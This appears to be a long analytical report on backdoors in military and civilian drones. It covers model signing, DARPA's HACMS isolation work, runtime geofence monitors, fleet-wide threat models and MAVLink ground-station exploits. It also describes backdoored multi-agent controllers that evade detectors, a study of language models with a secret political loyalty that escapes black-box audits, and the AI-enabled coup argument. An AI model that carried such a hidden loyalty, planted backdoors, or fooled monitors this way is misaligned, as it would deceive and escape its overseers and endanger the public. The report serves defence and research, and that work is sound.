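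The manufacturer can sign the model much as it signs firmware. The signature should cover the weights, the network's structure and the code that prepares the camera images, because a change to any of them can alter the model's output. Signing stops an attacker from swapping the model on an update server or a memory card, and it lets a buyer confirm that the model on the drone is the one a laboratory inspected. It does not protect against a backdoor added before signing.

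A dataset record helps with the earlier stages. For every image or recording, it should list a fingerprint of the file, who supplied it, who labelled it and any later changes. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the manufacturer can find every model that used that supplier's material and retrain it without that material.

An auditor can also use the record to check a random sample against the original files. If 1% of a large dataset has wrong labels, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. In a small dataset, the auditor has to check a larger share. The robot arm that learned to move an extra blue cup was trained on 202 recordings for each task, only two of them poisoned, and an auditor would have had to watch about 157 of the 202 for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If the recordings are short, that would still take only a day or two. However, an auditor could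 miss poisoned images whose labels look right.

A buyer who has the data and the training program can have someone else retrain the model, then use the new version in place of the old one. Retraining removes a backdoor that the contractor added to the weights, but not one that comes from the data or from a pretrained model that both versions start from. Unlike with rebuilt firmware, a mismatch between the two versions is not evidence of tampering, because two honest training runs usually produce different weights.

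Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a trainer could instead give a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program. The buyer would have to supply the random numbers used in training or make sure they were truly random, since tampering with them is enough to plant the researchers' white-box backdoor. Producing such a proof currently takes much more computing than the training itself.

Most buyers will have neither the model's weights nor the staff to examine them, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep models secret. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or rely on a certification body. Such a body could inspect a manufacturer's weights and data in confidence and publish the fingerprint of the model it examined. Each customer could then check whether the file on their own drone matches that fingerprint.

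## Can a drone be built so that one compromised part cannot take it over?

Engineers can build a drone so that malicious software in one part cannot take over the rest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, demonstrated this in flight on a quadcopter and a helicopter in a programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. The approach works best for a part that doesn't need to steer the aircraft, such as the software for a camera. A neural network that steers the aircraft also needs a simple monitor that can override it before the drone hits the ground or leaves its permitted area. Neither protection stops a backdoored network from making a harmful choice that the monitor's rules allow.

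Designers can assume from the start that some component is hostile and let each component read and send only what it must. They don't need to know whether a component contains a backdoor or what would trigger it, which is useful when no inspection can certify a neural network as clean.

### The HACMS programme

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is the managers' account of DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS. The managers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the aircraft, including its source code, but had no physical access to it.

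DARPA first had professional hackers, the Red Team, attack the unmodified vehicles for six weeks. The quadcopter ran the multicopter version of ArduPilot. The hackers connected to it in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which weighs about two tonnes and can fly with or without a pilot. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team broke into it within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving other companies' components.

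Engineers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases, and the Red Team attacked the result after each one. In the first phase, the engineers wrote about 80,000 lines of new code for the quadcopter, much of it in Ivory, a language that rules out many of the memory errors attackers exploit. They also proved that the aircraft would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. The Red Team spent six weeks trying to get in by radio and failed. At that stage, the rebuilt quadcopter had only about 80% of the original's satellite waypoint navigation.

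The second phase is more relevant to backdoors, because the attackers started inside the aircraft. Both aircraft now had a flight computer, which kept the aircraft stable, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. On the quadcopter's mission computer, the engineers put the security-critical code in one partition and ordinary Linux with unverified camera software in another. Boeing set up the helicopter similarly.

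DARPA gave the Red Team full administrator control of the Linux partition, roughly what a backdoor in the camera software would give an attacker. After six weeks, the team had not broken out of the partition or disrupted either vehicle's operation from inside it. In one test, they destroyed the camera software from the partition while the quadcopter was flying, but every function needed for flight kept working.

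In the final phase, the engineers tested the Little Bird helicopter against two attacks that started on board. In one, a compromised maintenance device plugged into a USB socket carried a virus that tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, a simulated supply-chain attack, malicious camera software tried to change the waypoints and send the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. Cofer and colleagues report that the final software stopped both. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight near Mesa, Arizona, in which such attacks compromised some subsystems but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

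This is unusually good evidence for a defence against planted software, because the attackers had the source code and a foothold on board, and the aircraft were real. DARPA also brought the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker convention in 2021, where nobody managed to break into it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes an attack on a quadcopter with conventional software, in which hackers got in through its camera, overwrote the keys that protected its radio link and flew it back to their own base.

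Failed attacks still don't prove that no attack would work. The Red Team's final report called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) goes further, claiming that a proof of what software does and doesn't do "implies someone cannot hack it", but this is true only of attacks that the proof covers.

### How seL4 keeps the parts separate

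The partitions depended on seL4, a microkernel, or small operating system core, that controls each program's access to memory and devices. A program can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a record, kept by the kernel, that identifies the object and lists what the program may do with it.

On the quadcopter's mission computer, a command from the ground took this route:

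1. The radio component received an encrypted message. It had no key, so it could neither read the message nor forge one.
2. It passed the message to a separate cryptography component, the only one with the keys.
3. That component decrypted the message and discarded it if the authentication was wrong.
4. It sent valid commands on to the flight computer. No other component had a connection to the driver for that link.

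The Linux partition could pass image data to the cryptography component to send to the ground, but it had no capability for the keys or for the link to the flight computer. A backdoor in the camera software could therefore run any code it contained without being able to command the motors. A standard PX4 flight board has no such barrier between its modules.

seL4's developers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code behave exactly as a mathematical specification describes. This matters for backdoors in the kernel itself, because a secret password would be behaviour that the specification doesn't contain, and the proof would fail. For some processors they extended the proof to the compiled program, so, as Heiser (2020) points out, users do not need to trust the C compiler. Such a proof would rule out Thompson's compiler attack on the kernel. Other proofs show that a program cannot change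 or read another program's data unless the system's access policy allows it.

These guarantees depend on assumptions, and HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct. Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Glitch in the Sky* that briefly disturbing a processor's power supply can suppress PX4's failsafe logic, and a proof about software cannot rule that out. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) listed further gaps, including the kernel's start-up code and timing channels, through which a program can leak information by varying how long its work takes. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), researchers have since extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors but are still verifying the protection against timing channels.

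Gaps like these can matter in practice. Fisher and colleagues describe tests of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. Testers found errors in a part of the compiler that the proof didn't cover and in the hardware description that the proof relied on.

The kernel proof also does not show that the applications work correctly. Ivory prevented many crashes and memory errors in HACMS, but it did not guarantee that a program calculated the right answer. The Little Bird's flight computer ran a commercial operating system with no comparable proof. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

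The ground station is a larger gap. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, and they saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker took over that user's identity. Malware in mission-planning software, such as the file that attackers reportedly placed on the Quantum Systems update server, might be able to take over that identity and send the aircraft harmful commands with valid authentication.

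A neural network that chooses the drone's route or landing spot poses a similar problem, because it needs a channel to the flight computer. The quadcopter's camera software only marked objects of a chosen colour and sent video to the ground, so the engineers could cut it off from flight control without losing anything. seL4 can guarantee that the network uses only its permitted channel, but not that its commands make sense. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the worst an attacker in the Little Bird's camera partition could do was send incorrect data to the mission manager, which checked it. A program can easily check whether a coordinate lies within a range, but not whether a landing pad is clear.

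### What has reached drones in service?

Few drones in service are publicly known to have this kind of protection. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* labels the drone and the helicopter, both HACMS vehicles, as "Tech Demo". Other industries have commercial products that use seL4, including a voice system for air traffic controllers. The Foundation notes that many uses are not public, so some military drones may already run seL4.

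DARPA has continued the work in a programme called PROVERS. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, describes how Collins Aerospace put its mission software for small drones on seL4 without modifying it. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included real computer hardware. Two of its applications had to run outside seL4, because they didn't fit on one processor core and seL4's support for multiple cores was unfinished. The other applications shared a single partition, which protects what is outside it from them but does not protect them from each other. The team planned to add firewalls and a behaviour monitor later.

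In June 2025 DARPA announced that the US Air Force would apply formal methods, the mathematical techniques used in HACMS, to the MQ-9 Reaper. The Air Force chose this large armed drone partly because the technical and cultural barriers were relatively low, according to Defence Industry Europe's *DARPA and U.S. Air Force launch cyber resilience upgrade for MQ-9 Reaper*. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes the series of projects to which this one belongs. Each lasts about 24 months and is meant to measure the security gained and the cost, time and expertise required. On that schedule, results for the Reaper may not appear before 2027.

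Researchers are also trying to separate PX4's modules into compartments. *Flight To CHERI-UAV* (Ferraro, 2025) does this with CHERI, a processor design in which the hardware limits the memory that each piece of code can reach. In a preliminary test, the compartments added less than 3% to the computing load. The test used a reprogrammable chip and simulated flight because suitable drone hardware was not yet available.

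Some makers run flight control and AI on physically separate computers. The Technology Innovation Institute's *As Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Get Smarter, Can You Trust the Flight Controller?* says that the institute's Aegis flight controller does this, but gives no test results. A more modest step for owners of ordinary drones is to use a service from ArduPilot's developers that builds firmware with only the features and drivers a vehicle needs, which leaves fewer places for a backdoor.

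### A monitor that can overrule the network

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody can fully trust. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts: a capable but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches control between them.

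*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in a compact form. Let *u*₁ be the command from the untrusted controller, *u*₂ the command from the safe one and *C* the set of safe states. At each step the monitor sends the motors

*u*₁, if the state it predicts after *u*₁ lies in *C*,
*u*₂, otherwise.

The safe controller can be far less capable than the one it replaces, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. It might only be able to brake, hover and land. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed roll-and-pull-up manoeuvre.

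For a geofence, the boundary of the area where a drone may fly, a state is safe only if the drone can still stop in time. Suppose that the drone is flying straight at the boundary at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to begin braking and then slows by *a* metres per second every second. If its position could be wrong by *e* metres, it needs a distance of

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *e*

With *t* = 0.5, *a* = 5 and *e* = 5, the distances are:

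| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m | 10 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 5 m | 20 m |
| 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 5 m | 35 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 5 m | 55 m |

A monitor that checks ten times a second has to predict where the drone will be at the next check. At 15 m/s the drone covers 1.5 metres between checks. If it is 40 metres from the boundary, it will be 38.5 metres away at the next check, which is more than the required 35, so the monitor lets the network's command through. If it is 36 metres away, the prediction is 34.5 metres, and the safe controller takes over immediately.

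The guarantee holds only if these numbers are right. If a strong tailwind halved the braking to 2.5, the drone would travel 52.5 metres before it stopped. Starting 35 metres from the boundary, it would stop 17.5 metres past it. The designer therefore has to assume the weakest braking the drone might have, which makes the monitor step in earlier even on calm days.

The HACMS engineers added a geofence monitor of this kind in the third phase. On the Little Bird, they proved that the monitor's code was correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. A monitor that shared memory with a backdoored program would be much weaker, because the backdoor could change the position of the fence.

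### Testing the monitor against three hidden behaviours

Suppose a backdoored network orders a descent at 5 m/s that would crash the drone. If the safe controller needs half a second to react and can slow the descent by 4 m/s every second, the drone falls about 5.6 metres before it stops. With two metres allowed for errors in height, the monitor has to take over about 7.6 metres above the ground. It can do this without any information about the trigger.

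The monitor has to control the only route to the motors, or the backdoor could bypass it. It also has to let the drone land. A reasonable rule might permit a slow descent over an approved site, but a network that misclassifies a blocked pad as clear would land the drone on the obstacle without breaking that rule. To prevent this, the monitor would need its own obstacle sensor.

False position data is harder to deal with. Suppose the boundary lies 60 metres west of the route, and a backdoor in the satellite receiver moves the drone west by 0.2 metres a second, slowly enough to stay below the alarm threshold. The drone crosses the boundary after five minutes, but a monitor that uses the same position estimate still places it on its route. This can happen even if the monitor's code is provably correct and protected by seL4.

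The monitor therefore needs an independent source of position. Extra copies of the same receiver are not enough, because three receivers with the same backdoored firmware could all report the same false position. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes more generally that copies can share design faults, and different algorithms or types of sensor reduce this risk. A second satellite receiver from another company would help against a backdoor in the first, but a spoofer could deceive both. A camera system that compares the ground with a stored map would protect against either attack, as long as its own software was sound.

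When two sources disagree, the monitor may have no way to determine which is right, but it can calculate the distance to the boundary from each and act on the shorter one. If the satellite receiver puts the drone 60 metres from the boundary and the camera puts it 30 metres away, the monitor uses 30. The drone then stays inside the boundary as long as at least one source is accurate to within the allowed error and the safe controller can still brake properly. However, an attacker who controls one source can make the monitor stop the drone for no reason. An unnecessary landing is usually less harmful than a flight into an airport, though it could ruin a military mission.

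Neither arrangement helps much if the network chooses the wrong object inside the permitted area. An inspection drone could photograph the wrong tower, or an armed drone could select the wrong vehicle, while its speed, height and position all stay within the limits.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to extend monitoring beyond physical safety by checking whether a command would still let a self-driving car pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A drone version might catch a route that skipped a tower or used too much of the battery. But to catch a wrong choice of vehicle, the monitor would have to recognise vehicles itself, which would make it too complex to verify. A second network from a different supplier, or a person who confirms the choice before the drone acts, could provide some protection.

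### What the protection costs

Extra computers and sensors add weight. The HACMS engineers mounted a separate mission computer on top of the quadcopter. The power a multicopter needs to hover rises roughly with its weight to the power of 1.5, so adding 100 grams to a one-kilogram drone increases that power by about 15%. A 25-minute flight would shrink to about 22 minutes. The same 100 grams would barely affect a large drone.

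seL4 passes messages between programs almost as fast as a comparable kernel without a proof. But on processors with several cores, the usual way of sharing the kernel can add about 50% to the processing time of its critical operations, according to the seL4 Foundation. Running a separate kernel on each core avoids most of this slowdown. The drone's software as a whole would slow down much less than 50%, because only work inside the kernel is affected.

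Proving seL4 correct took far more work than writing it. Fisher and colleagues report that the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine improving the tools. Heiser, who helped create seL4, puts its cost at about $400 a line, compared with $1,000 for INTEGRITY, a commercial high-security kernel. At $400 a line, verifying an autopilot of 500,000 lines would cost $200 million, so designers have good reason to verify only the kernel, the monitor and the safe controller.

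Geofence monitors also restrict ordinary flying. With the figures in the table, if a drone crossed a yard 70 metres wide at 15 m/s, the monitor would take control halfway across. At 5 m/s, the drone could fly to within 10 metres of the far side. An operator who finds this annoying may be tempted to turn the monitor off.

Certification takes time, but if a maker can show that separation stops the neural network from interfering with the monitor, it may be able to update the network without certifying the monitor again. The seL4 Foundation's 2026 programme describes a deadlock in which regulators hesitate to require formal proofs because the tools are immature and too few people are trained, while companies hesitate to invest in tools or training because nobody requires the proofs.

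AI may reduce the cost of the proofs. At the same meeting, researchers presented AI agents that write models, code and tests for systems based on seL4, with people checking the work at set points. Those people would need to read the specification with particular care, because a proof shows only that the code matches its specification and would not catch a backdoor written into both.

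## Who could backdoor a whole fleet, and what would it give them?

Anyone who controls something that many drones share could plant a backdoor in a whole fleet. That might be the autopilot's code, a trained model, a signing key or an update server. The manufacturer has the easiest access, and a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the manufacturer can get nearly the same access. Either could use the backdoor to spy through the fleet or to ground it at the start of a war. Taking command of the fleet to fight with it would be much harder. Even so, some researchers fear that a small group could one day seize power in its own country with autonomous forces that are secretly loyal to it.

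There is no public record of a backdoor taking effect across a fleet in flight. The evidence comes from simulated teams, tests on language models and an audit of ground software.

### Shared software as a single point of failure

Suppose an army has 100 drones, each with a 1% chance of carrying a backdoor, so that on average one drone has it. If an attacker has to break into every drone separately, the chance of backdooring half of them is practically zero. If all 100 take their updates from one server, and that server has a 1% chance of delivering a backdoor, the average is still one drone, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 have it.

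Buying from several suppliers changes the risk of a backdoor. In this table, each supplier independently has a 1% chance of shipping one. In the last row, all the suppliers also use the same outside component, which has its own 0.5% chance of containing a backdoor.

| Source of the 100 drones | Chance that at least 25 have a backdoor | Chance that all 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 1% |
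| Four unrelated suppliers, 25 drones each | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Four suppliers with a shared component | 4.4% | 0.5% |

A mixed fleet is more likely than a uniform one to contain some backdoored drones, but far less likely to be backdoored entirely. A single component shared across the fleet removes most of that protection.

Drones of different brands share components. A talk announcement from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas describes PX4 as common in vehicles from self-driving trucks to military-grade drones. The Dronecode Foundation, an open-source drone software organisation, reports that competing companies connected their products through a draft military version of MAVLink in less than 48 hours. Companies can share a protocol without sharing code, since each can write its own implementation. But a shared protocol can still spread a weak default, such as the missing authentication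 described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), which affects every PX4 drone with signing turned off.

A large fleet also makes an unreliable backdoor more useful. One that works 60% of the time is a poor way to sabotage a particular drone, but in a fleet of 1,000 it would affect about 600.

A large fleet is more likely than a single drone to set off a backdoor by accident. If a trigger turns up by chance in one flight in 10,000, a single drone that flies daily would meet it about once in 27 years, but a fleet of 1,000 such drones would meet it about every ten days. An attacker targeting the whole fleet therefore needs a much rarer trigger, such as a long secret message, or a date that sets off every drone before anyone can learn from the first failure.

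### Who might plant it?

| Planter | Likely way in | Likely aim | What could expose the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | A break-in at a supplier, a recruited employee or a patient open-source contributor | Spying, or disabling the fleet in a crisis | Traces of the break-in, or an update that nobody expected |
| Manufacturer under state pressure | Its own developers, signing key and update server | The aims of the state that applies the pressure | An employee who talks, or outside analysis of the firmware |
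| Criminal group | Stolen passwords or a badly protected server | Ransom, or data to sell | Its own ransom demand |
| Insider | Legitimate access to code, training data or keys | Revenge, money or relief from blackmail | Access records and a short list of suspects |
| AI system that writes or trains the software | The work that people assign to it | An aim that someone trained into it, or one that nobody intended | Review of its code, data and activity logs |

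Intelligence services have the clearest record of sabotaging machinery. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI, cites two precedents. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton targeted the safety controllers of an industrial plant. Stuxnet also played back normal readings to the plant's operators while the machines failed, much as a backdoored drone might send false telemetry. But researchers found both programs, after Stuxnet spread far beyond its target and Triton accidentally shut the plant down. The intruders at Quantum Systems were also exposed within weeks.

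A manufacturer under state pressure can avoid much of the risk of discovery by keeping its drones clean until the state demands a backdoor. It controls the update server and the signing key, so it can then send the backdoor as an update. The customer's best defence is to stop accepting updates when a crisis begins, or to test every update on a few drones first. To get around these defences, the manufacturer would have to plant the backdoor in advance, which would give auditors a chance to find it. The manufacturer would also risk its export business, since one proven case could drive away customers everywhere.

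Criminals have less use for a backdoor that stays hidden for years. A group that wants a ransom has to reveal itself, and office computers are usually easier targets than aircraft. An insider could do great damage at one company, but investigators would start with the people who had access.

Several competing manufacturers may use the same AI model to write code, so a tampered model could weaken products that otherwise have nothing in common. There is no known drone incident in which an AI system appears to have planted a backdoor, and the best-documented case of a model writing less secure code for some customers was probably an accident.

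The manufacturer and the foreign intelligence service therefore seem the most serious threats to a whole fleet. They would probably gain a weapon that works only once, because after the first mass failure the owner would ground the drones and look for the cause. Whoever planted the backdoor has good reason to save it for a time when losing the drones for a few days would matter a great deal.

### From one infected drone to the rest

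An attacker might also start with a single drone, as security researcher Nick Aleks described in a talk in Prague in October 2026. A handful of operators may now supervise dozens or hundreds of drones, so the ground station is a more valuable target than any one aircraft.

Aleks audited six projects that use MAVLink: Mission Planner, QGroundControl, MAVSDK, MAVProxy, MAVROS and DroneKit. Some are ground control programs and others connect drones to other software. All six had the same basic flaw in their trust boundary, the point where a program should start checking data from outside. The audit produced 14 findings, including two complete ways to run an attacker's code on the operator's computer.

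The infection could spread like this:

1. A backdoor in one drone sends harmful data to the ground station among its normal messages.
2. The ground software mishandles the data and runs the attacker's code.
3. That code uses the station's own authority to send commands or new settings to the other drones.

Aleks demonstrated weaknesses that make the second step possible. The third step relies on a ground station's normal permissions, although secure boot should stop the station from installing altered firmware. Message signing would not prevent the first step, because the infected drone has a valid key.

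An infected drone might not need the control station to attack the others. In *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, a summary of the talk, Laskov (2026) points out that drones in a group already trust one another to some extent. If they all store the same MAVLink key, an infected drone could sign commands to its neighbours. Giving each drone its own key would prevent that. Operators could also isolate the program that reads incoming messages from the one that holds the keys, as engineers did on the quadcopter in DARPA's HACMS programme.

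Nothing suggests that anyone planted these vulnerabilities. They still weaken the case for relying on a variety of suppliers, because six separately developed projects had the same flaw.

### One backdoored member of a team

A backdoored drone could also harm its teammates without infecting them. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in StarCraft, a strategy game that researchers use to study cooperation. Each unit in a team had its own controller, trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers retrained only one of them. The trigger was a short series of movements by a nearby enemy unit.

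With a learning method called VDN, the teams won this share of their games:

| Team size | Training games poisoned | Clean team | Backdoored team, no trigger | Backdoored team, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 2% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 5% | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |

A second method gave similar results. Teams trained with a third, MAPPO, still won 13% to 18% of their games after the trigger.

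The backdoored unit left the main fight but stayed within sight of its teammates. Some of them followed it into bad positions, and the team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time. During training, Fang and colleagues had rewarded the unit for bringing its teammates closer to situations that had preceded past defeats, and for making them change their next action. The team's win rate fell by 84.4% with only the first reward, by 16.4% with only the second, and by 96.7% with both.

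The results partly reflect how evenly matched these battles are. A team of three that loses one member's help loses a third of its strength, and might lose most games even if that unit stood still. Fang and colleagues don't report how a team with an idle unit would do. The weak result from the second reward suggests that the unit's particular behaviour mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the collapse came from misleading the others.

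Another experiment used a pursuit game, closer to a task that drones might perform, in which eight agents had to surround ten moving targets. The backdoor made the team slower to catch its targets, and the effect lasted for a while after the attack ended because the other agents were out of position.

Two standard detectors that look for unusual activity inside the network could not separate triggered from ordinary samples. A third, designed for reinforcement learning, found the backdoor in only two of nine cases. It looks for a sudden fall in reward while the trigger is present, but this backdoor acted only after the trigger was gone.

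*A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) describes an earlier version of the attack, with a success rate of 91.6%. Drones that keep learning in service and share what they learn could also be vulnerable to a backdoor split among several agents, so that none of them carries all of it. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes such an attack, in which a clean agent that learns from all of them combines the parts in its own controller.

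A newer defence watches what a controller does and makes no attempt to find the trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the probability *p* that the controller gives to each possible action with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from clean runs:

drift score = ½ × sum of ((*p* − μ) / σ)² over all actions

If a controller normally gives "turn left" a probability of 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a jump to 30% adds 8 to the score. The researchers found that backdoors shift these probabilities slightly even when the trigger is absent, and they report that their defence outperformed earlier ones in both single-agent and team games.

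After several high scores in a row, the defence can replace the controller's action with the one that was most common at the same point in clean runs. That may work in a repetitive game, but a drone repeating an earlier action could hit something that wasn't there on earlier flights. Handing control to a simple safe controller would be better. The owner would also need flight records from when the backdoor was certainly inactive.

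### The argument about AI-enabled coups

The most far-reaching concern is that a backdoor could help somebody take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. The report is about future AI systems that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and drones are only part of its argument.

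The report starts with how coups work without AI, as does AXRP's interview about it, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The plotters need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

As applied to armed forces, the argument goes like this:

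1. Armies replace soldiers with autonomous systems, perhaps hastily, because they fear falling behind their rivals.
2. These systems obey one leader, either openly or through a loyalty that somebody has hidden in them.
3. Many systems derive from the same few models, so a loyalty hidden in one model can end up in a large part of the force.
4. The loyal systems carry out orders that soldiers would have refused.
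5. They seize enough key places and people that the rest of the army decides not to resist.

A force that openly obeys only the president may be dangerous, but it has no backdoor. A hidden loyalty is closer to a backdoor, though it can be more flexible than those in the robot experiments, because the system could recognise many situations in which it can help the person it secretly serves and choose a different action in each.

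Of the people who could plant a backdoor, Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive could order AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models without any employee knowing. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on to the next until an army used one of the models.

They recommend that developers audit their models for hidden loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Governments should oversee AI projects more closely, set rules for their own use of AI and buy AI for critical systems from several providers. Military AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, would restore some of the check that soldiers provide. This safeguard would be difficult to build into a drone, since a simple monitor can check whether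 the drone stays within a boundary but cannot tell a lawful order from an unlawful one.

### Can a model have a hidden loyalty today?

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. Otherwise, the models were meant to behave normally.

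The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not fit the condition, and in at most 1% of those where another politician would have benefited. These figures depended on training with many counterexamples. A version trained without them acted for the wrong politician in 19% of cases.

Auditors who could only question the models found nothing with five fixed methods when they didn't know whom a model served, even if they knew what activated its loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers.

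Inspecting the training data worked much better. Another language model read samples of the training conversations and identified poisoned ones, even in a dataset where they made up only about 3%, though its precision fell as that share shrank. The loyalty also took far more training than a simple backdoor. A fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while training the loyalty on a diluted dataset involved about 48,000 exposures to poisoned examples. An auditor would therefore have plenty to find, as long as the developer hands over the real data.

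The experiment tested chatbots that gave bad advice, so it provides little evidence about whether a drone could recognise a political opportunity and act on it. It is better evidence that a buyer who can only question a model should not expect to find out whose interests it serves.

### How well does the coup argument hold up?

Buying drones from several suppliers is a good protection, and Davidson and colleagues recommend it. If only a quarter of a country's drones are secretly loyal, the other three-quarters could oppose them. But this works only if the suppliers don't depend on the same AI model and commanders react quickly. The StarCraft experiment also suggests that one hostile member can ruin the work of clean teammates. Those teammates had trained together, though, and drones from different companies might depend on one another less.

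People are a stronger obstacle today. Drones need crews to move, charge, arm and repair them, and any of these people could refuse. They might not know at first what they were helping with, since loading weapons for a coup looks the same as loading them for an exercise, but they could refuse to reload once the coup had begun. *AI-Enabled Coups* responds that machines may eventually do these jobs too. That is reasonable for the future the report describes, but a plotter would then have to control the maintenance robots as well as the drones.

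Small drones also have trouble holding what they seize. Keeping ten quadcopters over a building for a day would take 576 flights of 25 minutes each, and at least 34 aircraft in rotation if recharging takes an hour. Small drones could kill a leader or close an airport, but they could not arrest a cabinet or run a ministry. Larger aircraft fly for much longer, but they need runways and carry few weapons. Davidson and colleagues point out that small parts of an army have taken power before because the rest did not fight back. Drones might begin a takeover, but making it last would probably require ground robots or human supporters.

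The plotters would also have to avoid discovery for years, through tests, repairs and software updates. Loyalty to a named person is risky because anyone who finds it learns whom to suspect. The plotters could avoid that risk by making the loyalty to whoever holds a secret cryptographic key. The report's answer is that an AI company could be far ahead of the officials who inspect its systems, and that plotters who use AI to do the work have fewer people to keep quiet. Both points are plausible, but Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that inspectors would have a better chance of finding the backdoor if they could see all of the training data.

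With today's drones, a hidden loyalty could help a coup that already has human support but could hardly replace that support. Sabotage by a foreign state is the more immediate danger, because grounding a fleet requires no crews, ammunition or political judgement.

A plotter who did rely on autonomous forces would, like any other buyer, risk losing control of them. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily have people control it at the same time. If the systems had aims of their own, or if somebody else had planted a second loyalty in them, the plotter might find out only after the coup.

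## Do bans, approved lists and security laws reduce the risk?

Bans and security laws probably reduce some of the risk, but there is no public evidence that any of them has prevented or exposed a backdoor in a drone. American rules are mostly based on where a drone comes from. They make the country less dependent on manufacturers that a rival government could pressure, but they do little about a break-in at an American manufacturer. The European Union's main law covers how manufacturers of any nationality handle security, and most of its duties don't begin until December 2027.

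### The American rules on origin

The United States first restricted what its own government could buy. The American Security Drone Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2024, bars federal agencies from buying or operating drones from companies based in China or under Chinese control. Since December 2025 it has also barred police forces, universities and others from spending federal grants on these drones. The act doesn't restrict purchases made with private money.

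Section 1709 of the authorisation act for 2025 targeted the wider market. It gave national security agencies a year to decide whether equipment from DJI and another Chinese maker, Autel Robotics, posed an unacceptable risk. If they reached no decision, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, had to put the equipment on its Covered List anyway. A product on this list cannot get the FCC authorisation that almost any device with a radio needs before it goes on sale.

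On 21 December 2025, days before the deadline, a group of agencies convened by the White House went much further, declaring that all foreign-made drones posed an unacceptable risk. The next day the FCC listed them all, along with the section 1709 equipment, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025). The listing also covers foreign-made "critical components", which include flight controllers, ground control stations, navigation systems, cameras, batteries and motors, and any software that goes with them.

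The listing applies mainly to new models. The FCC (2025) explained in its FAQ that people could still import, sell and use any model it had already authorised. A new model or variant needs a new authorisation (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026). A shop could therefore keep selling an older DJI drone but not its successor, even if both took their updates from the same server.

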